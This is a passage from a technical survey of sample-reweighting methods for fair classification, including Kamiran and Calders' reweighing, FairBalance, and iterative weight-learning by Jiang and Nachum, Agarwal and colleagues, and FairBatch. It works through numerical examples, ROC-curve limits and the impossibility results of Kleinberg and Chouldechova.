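Kamiran and Calders say only that a classifier trained on discrimination-free data is "likely" to make less discriminatory predictions. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013) concede in a later chapter, *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, that pre-processing offers "no guarantee about the degree of discrimination in the final classifier".

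A proof in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020), a paper on weighting for text classifiers, helps to locate the problem. A group's rate of positive predictions depends on its labels and on how the classifier treats each label:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid S=a) = \sum_{y} P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, S=a)\,P(Y=y \mid S=a).$$

Demographic parity holds if the labels are independent of the group and the predictions depend on the group only through the label. Reweighing makes the labels independent of the group only in the weighted data. It does not change each group's base rate among the people who later receive decisions.

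For example, suppose the only feature besides the group is a test that comes out high for 70% of positives and 20% of negatives in both groups. The 200 people then divide as follows.

| Group and test result | Positives | Negatives | True probability | Threshold after weighting | Weighted number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 35 | 10 | 78% | 65% | 37.5 |
| A, low | 15 | 40 | 27% | 65% | 62.5 |
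| B, high | 14 | 16 | 47% | 32% | 37.5 |
| B, low | 6 | 64 | 9% | 32% | 62.5 |

Without weights, the best classifier predicts positive for the 45 people in group A with a high result and for nobody in group B, a gap of 45 points. With weights, it predicts positive for everyone with a high result. In the weighted data, that is 37.5 out of 100 in each group, which is parity. In the unweighted data, it is 45 out of 100 in group A and 30 out of 100 in group B, so a gap of 15 points remains.

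The classifier in this example has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both groups. Whenever that is so, the remaining gap is

$$(\pi_A - \pi_B)\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}),$$

where TPR and FPR are the two rates. Here it is 30 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 15 points. A more informative test would leave a larger gap, and a perfect one would leave all 30 points, whatever the weights. The error-free decision tree of Hastings Blow and colleagues is an extreme case, since its gap on COMPAS was still 14 points after weighting.

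Other results show the same partial correction. In one of the COMPAS comparisons by Hastings Blow and colleagues, weighting cut the gap from 27 to 12 points for logistic regression, from 41 to 20 for naive Bayes and from 38 to 16 for a random forest. Doubts about their test procedure apply to these figures too. But Ionescu and colleagues used separate test records and also found that weighting brought the groups' rates of positive predictions closer together.

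Predictions can also depend on group among people with the same label, and then parity fails even in the weighted data. Suppose the test carried no information about group B. Everyone in that group would have a weighted probability of 35%, below the cut-off of one half, so nobody in it would get a positive prediction, while 37.5% of group A still would.

The 0.5 cut-off causes this failure. When a logistic regression has no penalty and takes the group as an input, training makes each group's weighted errors sum to zero, so the weighted average score is 35% in both groups. But the share of people who score above 0.5 can still differ between the groups.

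Work on pre-processing often bridges these gaps with an assumption about the model. Islam and colleagues describe reweighing as assuming that predictions reasonably approximate the true labels. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) assumes a "reasonable" classifier, one that closely approximates the distribution of its training data. In the table above, the classifier matches the weighted distribution exactly and still leaves a 15-point gap among the actual people.

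The problem is greater when one organisation prepares the data and another trains the model. *ABCFair* (2024) points out that dataset providers cannot guarantee the fairness of classifiers that others build from their data. Only a test of the finished model on unweighted records shows how large the gap is.

### Several groups and small cells

The formula works unchanged for any number of groups. Kamiran and Calders studied the two-group case and suggest merging several groups into two, a disadvantaged group and everyone else, but warn that this loses detail. For example, suppose group B consists of two subgroups of 50 people each, with 5 and 15 positives. Group B's weights of 1.75 and 0.8125 give the group as a whole the intended base rate of 35%, but the weighted base rate is 19% in the first subgroup and 48% in the second. Separate weights for the subgroups would bring both to 35% but reduce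 the effective sample size from 179 to 164.

Balancing one attribute can also worsen the gap on another. Kamiran and colleagues warn that removing a gap by gender may introduce one by age. A similar problem occurs in the example of the ten job applicants, where the data also record whether each applicant is a native. Before weighting, 5 of the 6 natives and 1 of the 4 non-natives succeeded, a gap of 58 points. The weights that equalise the success rates of women and men raise this gap to 70 points, mainly because the only rejected man is a non-native and his record has a weight of 2.

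Treating every combination of attributes as its own group avoids this, but the cells shrink quickly as attributes are added. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and two labels make 20 cells. If a combination has 20 members, only one of them positive, and 35% of all records are positive, that one record gets a weight of 7. Such a weight is unstable, since a second positive among the 20 would halve it to 3.5.

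If a group has no records with a given label, the formula divides by zero. Reweighting can't fix this because there are no records to weight, so the developer has to collect more data or merge the group with another.

### Implementation in AIF360

AIF360 implements reweighing in its `Reweighing` class. The user specifies a privileged and an unprivileged group. The `fit` method computes the four weights, and `transform` returns a copy of the dataset in which only the instance weights differ.

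The code sums existing weights where the formula counts records, then multiplies each record's existing weight by its new one. This matters for survey data, where each record may already represent a different number of people. Records in neither group keep their old weights but still count towards the overall base rate that the reweighting gives both groups.

AIF360 also has a version for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, which accepts more than two groups and more than two labels. It computes weights for every combination of the protected attributes the user names. By default it uses all protected attributes in the dataset, so a user who keeps the default may create cells with very few examples without noticing. The function returns both the unchanged features and the new weights. This doesn't fit scikit-learn's usual interface, so AIF360 provides a wrapper called `ReweighingMeta`.

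The library's notebook *tutorial credit scoring* measures a gap of 17 points in favourable outcomes in the training data and then applies reweighing. Measuring the gap again on the weighted data is a useful check for coding errors, because it should be zero by construction, even before a model is trained.

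## Weights aimed at false positives, equalised odds and overall error

Reweighing targets demographic parity, but it also changes each group's error rates, and in the example with a single test result it made them equal across groups. Other methods set the cell weights to target error rates directly.

### Which weight moves which rate

A larger weight on a group's negatives raises the group's threshold, so fewer of its members get a positive prediction and the false positive rate falls. The true positive rate usually falls too, because some who lose a positive prediction are true positives. A larger weight on the group's positives has the opposite effect, as in the three-band example, where a weight of 3 raised both rates. Giving the negatives a weight of 3 as well would undo both changes.

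A developer can close a gap in false positive rates from either side. More weight on the negatives of the group with the higher rate removes false positives there, and less weight on the negatives of the other group adds some. The most accurate solution does a little of both. To find it, add a multiple $t$ of the gap to the overall error rate and minimise the sum:

$$P(\hat Y \neq Y) + t\,(\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B).$$

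Let $p_{a,y}$ again be a cell's share of the population. Negatives now get weight $1 + t/p_{A,0}$ in group A and $1 - t/p_{B,0}$ in group B, while positives keep weight 1. These weights give the thresholds that Zeng and colleagues derive for false positive rate balance. For equal opportunity, negatives have weight 1, and positives get weight $1 - t/p_{A,1}$ in the group with the higher true positive rate and $1 + t/p_{B,1}$ in the other.

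In the 200-person population with $t = 0.05$, the weights and thresholds are as follows.

| Target | A, positive | A, negative | B, positive | B, negative | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate balance | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.8 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The smallest cell, group B's positives, gets the largest change. As with demographic parity, the developer has to search for the $t$ that brings the gap down to the target.

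If people fall into only a few score bands, there may be no thresholds that give exactly equal rates. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) proves that, in this case, the most accurate classifier with equal false positive rates still uses one threshold per group but may decide cases on the threshold at random. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) proves a similar result for a wider family of group constraints. Training weights alone cannot make a classifier decide these cases at random.

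### FairBalance

Yu and colleagues developed FairBalance for equalised odds. Like reweighing, it needs only counts. Each record's weight is the size of its group divided by the size of its cell:

$$w(a,y) = \frac{n_a}{n_{a,y}}.$$

| Cell | Records | Reweighing weight | FairBalance weight | Weighted count, FairBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 50 | 0.7 | 2 | 100 |
| Group A, negative | 50 | 1.3 | 2 | 100 |
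| Group B, positive | 20 | 1.75 | 5 | 100 |
| Group B, negative | 80 | 0.8125 | 1.25 | 100 |

Positives and negatives now count equally within each group. The thresholds are 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5 in group A and 1.25/(1.25 + 5) = 0.2 in group B, which are the groups' base rates. In any population, the best classifier under FairBalance weights predicts positive for anyone more likely to be positive than the average member of their group. Reweighing sets higher thresholds in this population, 0.65 and 0.32, because positives are a minority overall. FairBalance's weights are also more uneven, so its effective sample size is about 156, compared with 179 for reweighing.

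Yu and colleagues base the method on two propositions about "smoothed" error rates, which replace the share of people predicted positive with their average score. Write $m_{a,1}$ for the average score of group $a$'s positives and $m_{a,0}$ for that of its negatives. If training makes the weighted errors in each group sum to zero, then

$$w(a,1)\,n_{a,1}\,(1-m_{a,1}) = w(a,0)\,n_{a,0}\,m_{a,0}.$$

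The first proposition gives a necessary condition for smoothed equalised odds. If smoothed equalised odds holds, $m_{a,1}$ and $m_{a,0}$ are the same in every group. Rearranging the equation gives $m_{a,0}/(1-m_{a,1})$ as the ratio of weighted positives to weighted negatives, so this ratio must also be the same in every group. The exception is a perfect classifier, for which both sides are zero whatever the weights.

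The second proposition gives a sufficient condition for a weaker goal, a smoothed average odds difference of zero. If the ratio is 1:1 in every group, the equation reduces to $m_{a,1} + m_{a,0} = 1$. The sum of the two smoothed rates is then the same in every group, so the difference is zero.

Reweighing meets the first condition, since its ratio of positives to negatives is 70:130 in both groups, but not the second. Suppose positives have an average score of 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B. With FairBalance's 1:1 ratio, the negatives' averages must be 0.2 and 0.4, so the two averages sum to 1 in each group and the smoothed average odds difference is zero. With reweighing's ratio, the negatives' averages are 0.11 and 0.22, so the sums are 0.91 and 0.82 and the difference is 4.6 points. However, FairBalance's difference is zero because the smoothed true and false positive rates each differ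 by 20 points between the groups, in opposite directions, and these gaps cancel.

The proofs assume that the labels are correct and that the model's weighted errors sum to zero within each group. An intercept alone guarantees a zero sum only over the whole dataset. Unpenalised logistic regression meets the second assumption if group membership is an input. If sex and race are separate inputs, the weighted errors sum to zero for each sex and each race, but not necessarily for each combination of the two.

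### When equal label ratios are enough

The weights can achieve full equalised odds if the features have the same relationship to the label in both groups. By Bayes' rule, a person's odds of being positive are the group's average odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how common the person's features are among the group's positives divided by how common they are among its negatives. Weights that satisfy the necessary condition replace the group's average odds with the same number for everyone. Both groups then have the same cut-off on the likelihood ratio, which is 1 with FairBalance and, in the 200-person population, 1.86 with reweighing.

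In the test example, a high result had a likelihood ratio of 70/20 = 3.5 in both groups, and a low result had 30/80 = 0.375. Both methods therefore predict positive for everyone with a high result, and equalised odds holds exactly. *FairReweighing* (2025), which extends reweighing to numerical labels, proves more generally that the trained model satisfies equalised odds on its training data if the features are independent of the group given the label. Real features seldom meet this condition. For example, a credit history may predict repayment well in one group and poorly in another with shorter records.

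### Results on eight datasets

Yu and colleagues tested the methods on eight public datasets with logistic regression. They repeated each test 30 times, each time training on a random 70% of the records and testing on the rest, and reported medians. In datasets with two sensitive attributes, such as sex and race, they compared all four combinations and reported the largest gap between any two.

| Dataset | Weights | Accuracy | True positive rate gap | Average odds difference | Smoothed average odds difference |
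|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None | 85% | 19 points | 14 points | 14 points |
| Adult | Reweighing | 84% | 17 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| Adult | FairBalance | 81% | 8 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| COMPAS | None | 67% | 23 points | 31 points | 15 points |
| COMPAS | Reweighing | 67% | 11 points | 7 points | 3 points |
| COMPAS | FairBalance | 66% | 7 points | 5 points | 2 points |
| Credit card default | None | 81% | 4 points | 6 points | 8 points |
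| Credit card default | Reweighing | 81% | 1 point | 5 points | 1 point |
| Credit card default | FairBalance | 69% | 17 points | 13 points | 1 point |

On Adult, FairBalance reduced the gaps much further than reweighing but lowered accuracy by four points instead of one. On COMPAS, either method achieved most of the improvement with almost no loss of accuracy. Results on a bank marketing dataset were similar to those on Adult. The average odds difference fell from 9 points to 4 with reweighing and 2 with FairBalance, but only FairBalance lowered accuracy, from 90% to 84%. On the three smallest datasets, with fewer than 700 records each, neither method detectably changed the average odds difference.

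The results support the theory within its limits. On the training data, FairBalance's smoothed average odds difference was at most 2 points in all eight datasets, but gaps in the true positive rate remained, for example 6 points on Adult and 13 on German credit data. Reweighing did better on the smoothed true positive gap, sharing the top rank on six datasets, compared with four for FairBalance. Yu and colleagues still recommend FairBalance because the average odds difference covers both error rates, but that argument is weaker if the gaps in the two rates can cancel each other out.

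FairBalance had a more serious limitation on the credit default data. It reduced the smoothed difference from 8 points to 1, as the theory predicts, but the difference in actual predictions more than doubled and accuracy fell by 12 points. As with reweighing, groups can have equal average scores but different shares of people above the 0.5 cut-off, so a developer who checks only the smoothed measure would miss the problem.

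### ROC curves and the limits of thresholds

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a score's true positive rate (vertical axis) against its false positive rate (horizontal axis) at every threshold. A threshold so high that nobody passes gives the point (0%, 0%). As the threshold falls, the point moves up and to the right until everyone passes, at (100%, 100%). The better the score separates positives from negatives, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner.

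Each group has its own ROC curve. For an ideal model that takes the group as an input, cell weights move each group's point along its curve without changing the curve. Real models come close to this. Under FairBalance, the area under the curve, a common summary of how well a score ranks people, went from 0.91 to 0.90 on Adult and stayed at 0.72 on the credit default data. FairBalance's accuracy losses on these datasets came almost entirely from the change in thresholds.

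Suppose that the features predict the label better in group A than in group B, and that the curves are straight between these points:

| False positive rate | True positive rate, group A | True positive rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 45% |
| 10% | 64% | 60% |
| 20% | 80% | 68% |
| 35% | 88% | 80% |

The developer can easily equalise one rate, but this leaves a gap in the other. Choosing the second row gives both groups a false positive rate of 10%, with a 4-point gap in true positive rates. Giving both groups a true positive rate of 80% requires a false positive rate of 20% for group A and 35% for group B. Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, but these curves meet only at the ends, where the classifier predicts the same thing for everyone.

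The curves also explain why FairBalance can disappoint. The slope of a group's curve at a threshold equals the likelihood ratio of the people on that threshold, so weights with equal label ratios select points where the curves have the same slope. FairBalance selects a slope of 1, and reweighing selects 1.86 in the 200-person population. With the curves above, the best classifiers are:

| Weights | Group A, false and true positive rate | Group B, false and true positive rate | Gaps |
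|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% and 80% | 5% and 45% | 15 and 35 points |
| Reweighing | 10% and 64% | 10% and 60% | 0 and 4 points |
| FairBalance | 20% and 80% | 10% and 60% | 10 and 20 points |

FairBalance's smoothed average odds difference is zero in this example, but the difference in actual predictions is 15 points. Reweighing does better because its slope happens to select nearby points on the two curves. With other curves, FairBalance could do better, as it did on Adult.

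Hardt and colleagues made the ROC argument in 2016 and proposed randomisation as a solution. A classifier that chooses between two thresholds at random can reach any point on the straight line between their points on the curve, and so any point below the curve. To match group B's false and true positive rates of 20% and 68%, the classifier applies the threshold that gives group A 10% and 64%, then gives everyone in group A who fails it a one in nine chance of a positive prediction. This makes predictions for group A worse than its features allow. The group with the lower curve therefore limits how well a classifier can perform under equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues consider this an advantage, because it gives developers a reason to collect better features for that group.

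*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) argues that randomisation treats individuals unequally, because people in one group don't get the random chance that people in the other group get. It also notes that with more than two groups the curves are very unlikely to cross at a single point, so combinations of sex and race make the problem harder. Cell weights produce fixed thresholds and cannot randomise. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) derives the exact conditions under which a classifier without randomness can satisfy equalised odds.

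### Approximate equalised odds

A developer who accepts small gaps has more room. Theorem 4.7 of Zeng and colleagues concerns the most accurate classifier whose true positive gap and false positive gap both stay within a cap $\delta$ greater than zero. According to the theorem, this classifier has one fixed threshold per group, with no randomness. In terms of weights, the solution combines the two corrections from the start of the section:

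| Cell | Weight |
|---|---|
| Group A, positive | $1 - t_1/p_{A,1}$ |
| Group A, negative | $1 + t_2/p_{A,0}$ |
| Group B, positive | $1 + t_1/p_{B,1}$ |
| Group B, negative | $1 - t_2/p_{B,0}$ |

Here $t_1$ corrects the true positive gap and $t_2$ corrects the false positive gap. If correcting one gap also brings the other within the cap, the other gap's number can stay at zero. Otherwise the developer has to solve for both numbers together.

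The theorem is compatible with Hardt and colleagues' argument when the curves are close together. With a cap of 4 points, the second row of the ROC table is acceptable, although the curves do not touch there. Problems arise when the gap between the curves is large relative to the cap. Zeng and colleagues prove in detail that suitable thresholds exist when one group has the higher rate on both measures, and call the remaining cases similar. But a group with a much better curve can have both a higher true positive rate and a lower false positive rate. The correction then moves both of that group's weights towards zero, where their ratio no longer defines a threshold. Such cases still require randomisation, so the theorem does not remove the limit that Hardt and colleagues found.

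### Overall error and whole-group weights

In symbols, the earlier breakdown of a group's overall error is

$$\text{error}_a = \pi_a\,\text{FNR}_a + (1-\pi_a)\,\text{FPR}_a,$$

where FNR is the false negative rate. If equalised odds holds, the gap in overall error is therefore $(\pi_A-\pi_B)(\text{FNR}-\text{FPR})$. In the test example, the false negative rate is 30% and the false positive rate is 20% in both groups, which leaves a gap of 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the two error rates are.

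Shifting weight between positives and negatives is a poor way to reduce overall error. It trades one type of error for the other, and an ideal model with equal weights already has the lowest total error in each group. With the ROC curves above, that minimum is 20% in group A and 15% in group B. No weights can reduce group A's error below 20%, so reweighting can close the gap only by increasing group B's error.

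Multiplying all of a group's weights by the same number has no effect on an ideal model that takes the group as an input, but it helps when the groups compete for a limited model. Suppose that 800 people in group A and 200 in group B must share one decision boundary, and that the model can choose between two:

| Boundary | Error, group A | Error, group B | Total mistakes | Weighted mistakes, group B × 1.5 |
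|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 30% | 140 | 170 |
| Second | 16% | 12% | 152 | 164 |

Without weights, training selects the first boundary. With a weight of 1.5 on everyone in group B, it selects the second, which cuts the gap from 20 points to 4. Group B then has 36 fewer mistakes and group A has 48 more.

Yu and colleagues tested whole-group weights indirectly, using a variant of FairBalance that sets each weight to $1/n_{a,y}$ so that every group has the same total weight. The average odds difference was slightly higher than with FairBalance, 5 points instead of 3 on Adult and 7 instead of 5 on COMPAS. Their models took the sensitive attributes as inputs, so theory predicts little benefit. They did not report gaps in overall error.

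### What no set of weights can achieve

Two impossibility results limit every method, including weighting. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions on a risk score:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of $v$, a share $v$ are positive.
- Balance for the positive class: positives have the same average score in both groups.
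- Balance for the negative class: negatives have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a score can meet all three only if the features allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. The core of the proof is short. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so $\pi_a = \pi_a m_{a,1} + (1-\pi_a)\,m_{a,0}$, or

$$\frac{m_{a,0}}{1-m_{a,1}} = \frac{\pi_a}{1-\pi_a}.$$

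If both averages are equal across groups, the left side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal too. The only exception is a perfect score, with averages of 1 and 0. A second theorem extends this result to approximate cases, where a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

The two balance conditions are the same as smoothed equalised odds, so weights that achieve it must break calibration when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. With FairBalance, a score of 0.5 in the 200-person population corresponds to a true probability of 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Correcting the scores restores calibration but brings back the gap.

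Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no predictions. Predictive parity holds when a positive prediction is equally likely to be correct in each group. This probability is the positive predictive value, PPV, and it is tied to the other rates by

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If the PPV is equal across groups but the base rates differ, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal, unless every positive prediction is correct and both false positive rates are therefore zero. In the Broward County data, the base rates are 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal PPVs and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate of black defendants 1.63 times that of white defendants. Chouldechova found that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity when the cut-off for "high risk" was a score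 of 4 or more, but had unequal error rates at every cut-off.

Weights for equalised odds have the reverse problem. In the test example, both groups have the same error rates, but 78% of positive predictions are correct in group A and 47% in group B. A loan officer or doctor who reads a positive prediction the same way for everyone would be misled about group B.

The measures also conflict with one another. When base rates differ between groups, equalised odds and demographic parity can both hold only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, which makes the classifier useless. Equalised odds and error-rate balance can both hold for a useful classifier, but only if its false positive and false negative rates are equal.

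For an ideal model that takes the group as an input, the four cell weights only set two thresholds, one per group. Closing a single gap leaves one threshold free to adjust for accuracy. Equalised odds needs both, and may still have no useful solution. However, one set of weights can reduce several gaps at once if the gaps are large to begin with, as on COMPAS. Yang and colleagues' claim that *IFFair* avoids conflicts between measures is therefore plausible for partial improvements, but it cannot hold when every gap must be zero.

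## Weights learned by repeated training and measurement

A developer can find the thresholds that close a gap by trial, since cell counts alone do not determine them. The developer trains a classifier, measures its gap, changes the weights in the direction that should shrink the gap, and trains again, stopping when the gap is small enough or no longer falls.

The best-known versions of this approach date from 2018 to 2023. Researchers have since tried other ways of finding weights and studied more closely what such methods can guarantee. Later sections cover two related methods. Group distributionally robust optimisation shifts weight to the group with the highest loss, and adversarially learned weights are used for data without group labels.

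### One round, and several more

The example in the section on demographic parity has 200 people with a test result. The result is high for 45 people in group A, 78% of whom are positive, and for 30 people in group B, 47% of whom are positive. With equal weights, the best classifier predicts positive for those 45 people in group A and for nobody in group B.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, give each group a number $\lambda_a$ that starts at zero. After each training run they update it by

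$$\lambda_a \leftarrow \lambda_a - \alpha\,(r_a - r),$$

where $r_a$ is the group's rate of positive predictions, $r$ is the overall rate and $\alpha$ is a step size. The group's positives then get a weight of $e^{\lambda_a}/(1+e^{\lambda_a})$ and its negatives a weight of $1/(1+e^{\lambda_a})$. These add up to 1, so by the threshold identity the group's new threshold is simply the weight on its negatives.

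The overall rate in the first round is 22.5%, so group A is 22.5 points above it and group B is 22.5 points below. With a step size of 2, $\lambda$ becomes −0.45 for group A and 0.45 for group B. In group B, positives now have a weight of 0.61 and negatives have a weight of 0.39. The threshold of 39% is below 47%, so the retrained classifier predicts positive for the 30 people in group B with a high result, and the gap falls from 45 points to 15.

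Reweighing also left a gap of 15 points in this population, and its formula has no second step. The loop continues:

| Round | $\lambda$ for group B | Threshold A | Threshold B | Positive predictions, A | Positive predictions, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 45% | 0% | 45 points |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| 7 | 1.20 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
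| 8 | 1.35 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0% | 30% | −30 points |
| 9 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 45% | 30% | 15 points |

In round 8, group A's threshold passes 78% and everyone in the group loses their positive prediction. The next update reverses this, and the loop then cycles through two rounds with a gap of 15 points and one with a gap of −30. A smaller step would delay the cycle and shrink the swings in $\lambda$, but it would not end the cycle, because no pair of fixed thresholds gives a useful classifier with a smaller gap on such coarse data. With more detailed features, the rates change gradually and the loop can settle.

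### Labels as a biased copy of fair ones

Jiang and Nachum derive their weights by assuming that true labels exist which satisfy the chosen fairness measure, and that someone recorded them with a bias but otherwise tried to be accurate. Formally, among all label probabilities with a given amount of bias, the recorded ones are the closest to the true ones. They define closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

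For demographic parity, the assumption implies that bias multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same factor:

$$\frac{\eta_{\text{recorded}}(x)}{1-\eta_{\text{recorded}}(x)} = e^{-\lambda_a}\,\frac{\eta_{\text{true}}(x)}{1-\eta_{\text{true}}(x)}.$$

Weighting positives and negatives in the ratio $e^{\lambda_a}$ to 1 cancels the factor by which bias changed the group's odds. For example, if bias halves the odds in group B, then $e^{\lambda_B}=2$. A person in that group with a true probability of 60% has odds of 1.5, which bias lowers to 0.75, a probability of 43%. Giving positives a weight of 2/3 and negatives a weight of 1/3 doubles the odds, which brings them back to 1.5.

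Their first theorem states that training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels with a different mix of features. In the example, the average weight is 0.48 for records of people with a true probability of 60% and 0.37 for those with a true probability of 20%. Errors on the first kind of record therefore count more in training. A sufficiently flexible model can fit both kinds, so the shift matters mainly for simple models.

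A second theorem bounds the distance between the learned classifier and the true label function. The bound shrinks slowly, in proportion to $n^{-1/(4+2D)}$, where $n$ is the number of records and $D$ the number of feature dimensions. With ten features, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as many records, although the rate improves if the data vary in only a few directions. The theorem assumes the correct values of $\lambda$ are already known and does not prove that the loop finds them.

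The main weakness is the assumption, because nobody can check it without the true labels. For demographic parity, it requires the groups to have equal true base rates. If women have more breast cancer than men, the method treats a correct difference as bias and trains the model to make errors. For equal opportunity and equalised odds, the fairness condition depends on the unknown true labels, so Jiang and Nachum approximate it with one constant for each group and label.

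They also tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose true labels are known. They changed the labels of a random 20% of training images to "2", then ran the loop until the classifier predicted "2" for 10% of images. Its accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 96.2%, compared with 88.2% without weights and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. The weights helped even though random relabelling violates the method's assumption about how labels become biased, under which an image that is certainly a 7 could never be labelled "2". But the method needed the correct share of 2s, 10%, and a developer with biased data on people doesn't have the equivalent figure.

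Jiang and Nachum's method got the smallest gap in 15 of 20 comparisons, which covered four fairness measures on each of five datasets. On Adult, it reduced the demographic parity gap from 11.7 to 0.4 points and raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5%. It did less well on COMPAS, where it reduced the equal opportunity gap from 23.7 to 7.7 points, while adjusting the predictions after training reduced the gap to 2.6 points with fewer errors. Enforcing demographic parity on COMPAS raised the error rate from 31.5% to 35.4% when the model took the sensitive attributes as inputs, and from 31.2% to 42.6% when it did not.

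### Fairness constraints as costs

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the recorded labels while keeping gaps between groups within a chosen limit. They make no assumption about label bias. Each constraint has a penalty that grows the more the classifiers trained so far have violated it. In each round, the algorithm converts the penalties into costs for individual records, trains an ordinary learner on those costs, and measures the violations again.

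For demographic parity, each error carries a penalty of 1, and each positive prediction in group $a$ carries an additional penalty of $\delta_a$. This additional penalty is positive for the group with too many positive predictions and negative for the other. If the groups are the same size, the two values of $\delta_a$ are equal in magnitude and opposite in sign.

A learner that accepts weights can handle these costs. The weight of a record is the difference between the cost of a positive prediction and that of a negative one, and its label is the cheaper of the two. If $\delta$ is 0.4 in group A and −0.4 in group B, all labels stay as they are. Positives have a weight of 0.6 in group A and 1.4 in group B, and negatives the reverse. If the extra costs grow to 1.2 and −1.2, two labels flip:

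| Record | Cost of a negative prediction | Cost of a positive prediction | Weight | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, positive | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Negative (flipped) |
| Group A, negative | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | Negative |
| Group B, positive | 1 | −1.2 | 2.2 | Positive |
| Group B, negative | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Positive (flipped) |

For a negative record in group B, the reward of 1.2 for a positive prediction now exceeds the ordinary penalty of 1 for the error. The net penalty is −0.2, which corresponds to a negative sample weight. Learners do not accept negative weights, so the method changes the label and makes the weight positive. This goes beyond reweighting as defined here, because the method trains on labels that differ from the recorded ones. Jiang and Nachum, whose own weights are always positive, warn that this may legally count as training on falsified data.

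Flipped labels are useful mainly when the model does not take the group as an input. If it does, the threshold in group $a$ is $(1+\delta_a)/2$, so an extra cost of 1 or −1 already gives everyone in the group the same prediction. For a model without the group as an input, suppose 60% of the people with certain features belong to group B and the true probability is the same in both groups. Extra costs of up to 1 can bring their common threshold no lower than 0.40, while costs of 1.2 lower it to 0.38.

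Agarwal and colleagues' method also handles the cycle in the worked example. It keeps the classifier from every round and picks one at random for each new person. Here, two-thirds of the classifiers have a gap of 15 points and one-third have a gap of −30 points, so the average gap is zero. Both groups then receive positive predictions 30% of the time. However, two people in group A with the same high test result can get different decisions by chance.

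Agarwal and colleagues prove that this randomised classifier has close to the lowest error possible under the constraints and nearly meets them on new data. For demographic parity, the bound on how far a group's rate can deviate from the overall rate is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the group's size, so it is ten times looser for a group of 100 people than for one of 10,000. The proof assumes a learner that always finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error. The logistic regression and boosted trees in their experiments minimise smoother losses instead, so the guarantee holds only approximately for them.

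The proof also gives an upper bound on the number of rounds. For demographic parity with two groups, the bound is $16B^2\log 5/\nu^2$, where $B$ caps the total penalty and $\nu$ is the tolerance for stopping early. With $B=10$ and $\nu=0.1$, that is about 257,000 training runs. The algorithm checks after every round whether it can stop, so it may need far fewer.

For a single deterministic classifier, Agarwal and colleagues propose a grid search, which trains one model for each of many values of $\delta$ and picks the best compromise. With two groups, the search covers one number for demographic parity and two for equalised odds. With four groups, it covers three and six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding. For demographic parity with two groups, the resulting thresholds are those that Zeng and colleagues later derived for the most accurate fair classifier,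 with $\delta_a = t/p_a$ in the group with more positive predictions.

In tests on four datasets, the randomised classifier matched or beat the alternatives. Reweighing gave good accuracy for the gap it reached, but the gap was often still large. AIF360 now includes the method. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation tools, notes that the gap between two groups can be up to twice the limit the user sets. This happens because the limit applies to each group's distance from the overall rate, and one group can be above that rate and the other below.

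### Changing how often each cell is drawn

The methods so far train a complete model in each round, whereas *FairBatch* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) adjusts the weights during a single training run. Neural networks and many other models learn from small random batches of records. Giving a cell a larger share of each batch has the same average effect as giving its records larger weights.

For equal opportunity, FairBatch keeps the total share of positives in a batch constant and moves part of it from one group to the other. Write $\lambda$ for the share of group B's positives, and $L_A$ and $L_B$ for the average loss on each group's positives. After each pass through the data, called an epoch, the update is

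$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,\text{sign}(L_B - L_A).$$

In the 200-person population from the background section, the classifier misses 40% of group B's positives and 20% of group A's. Group B's positives make up 10% of the records, and group A's make up 25%. With a step of 0.01, the next batch of 200 has 22 positives from group B instead of 20, and 48 from group A instead of 50. The update depends only on which group's loss is larger, so a one-point gap and a 20-point gap produce the same change.

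Zeng and colleagues derived weights for equal opportunity that make the same transfer, where $t$ is the share transferred. FairBatch in effect searches for $t$ while the model trains.

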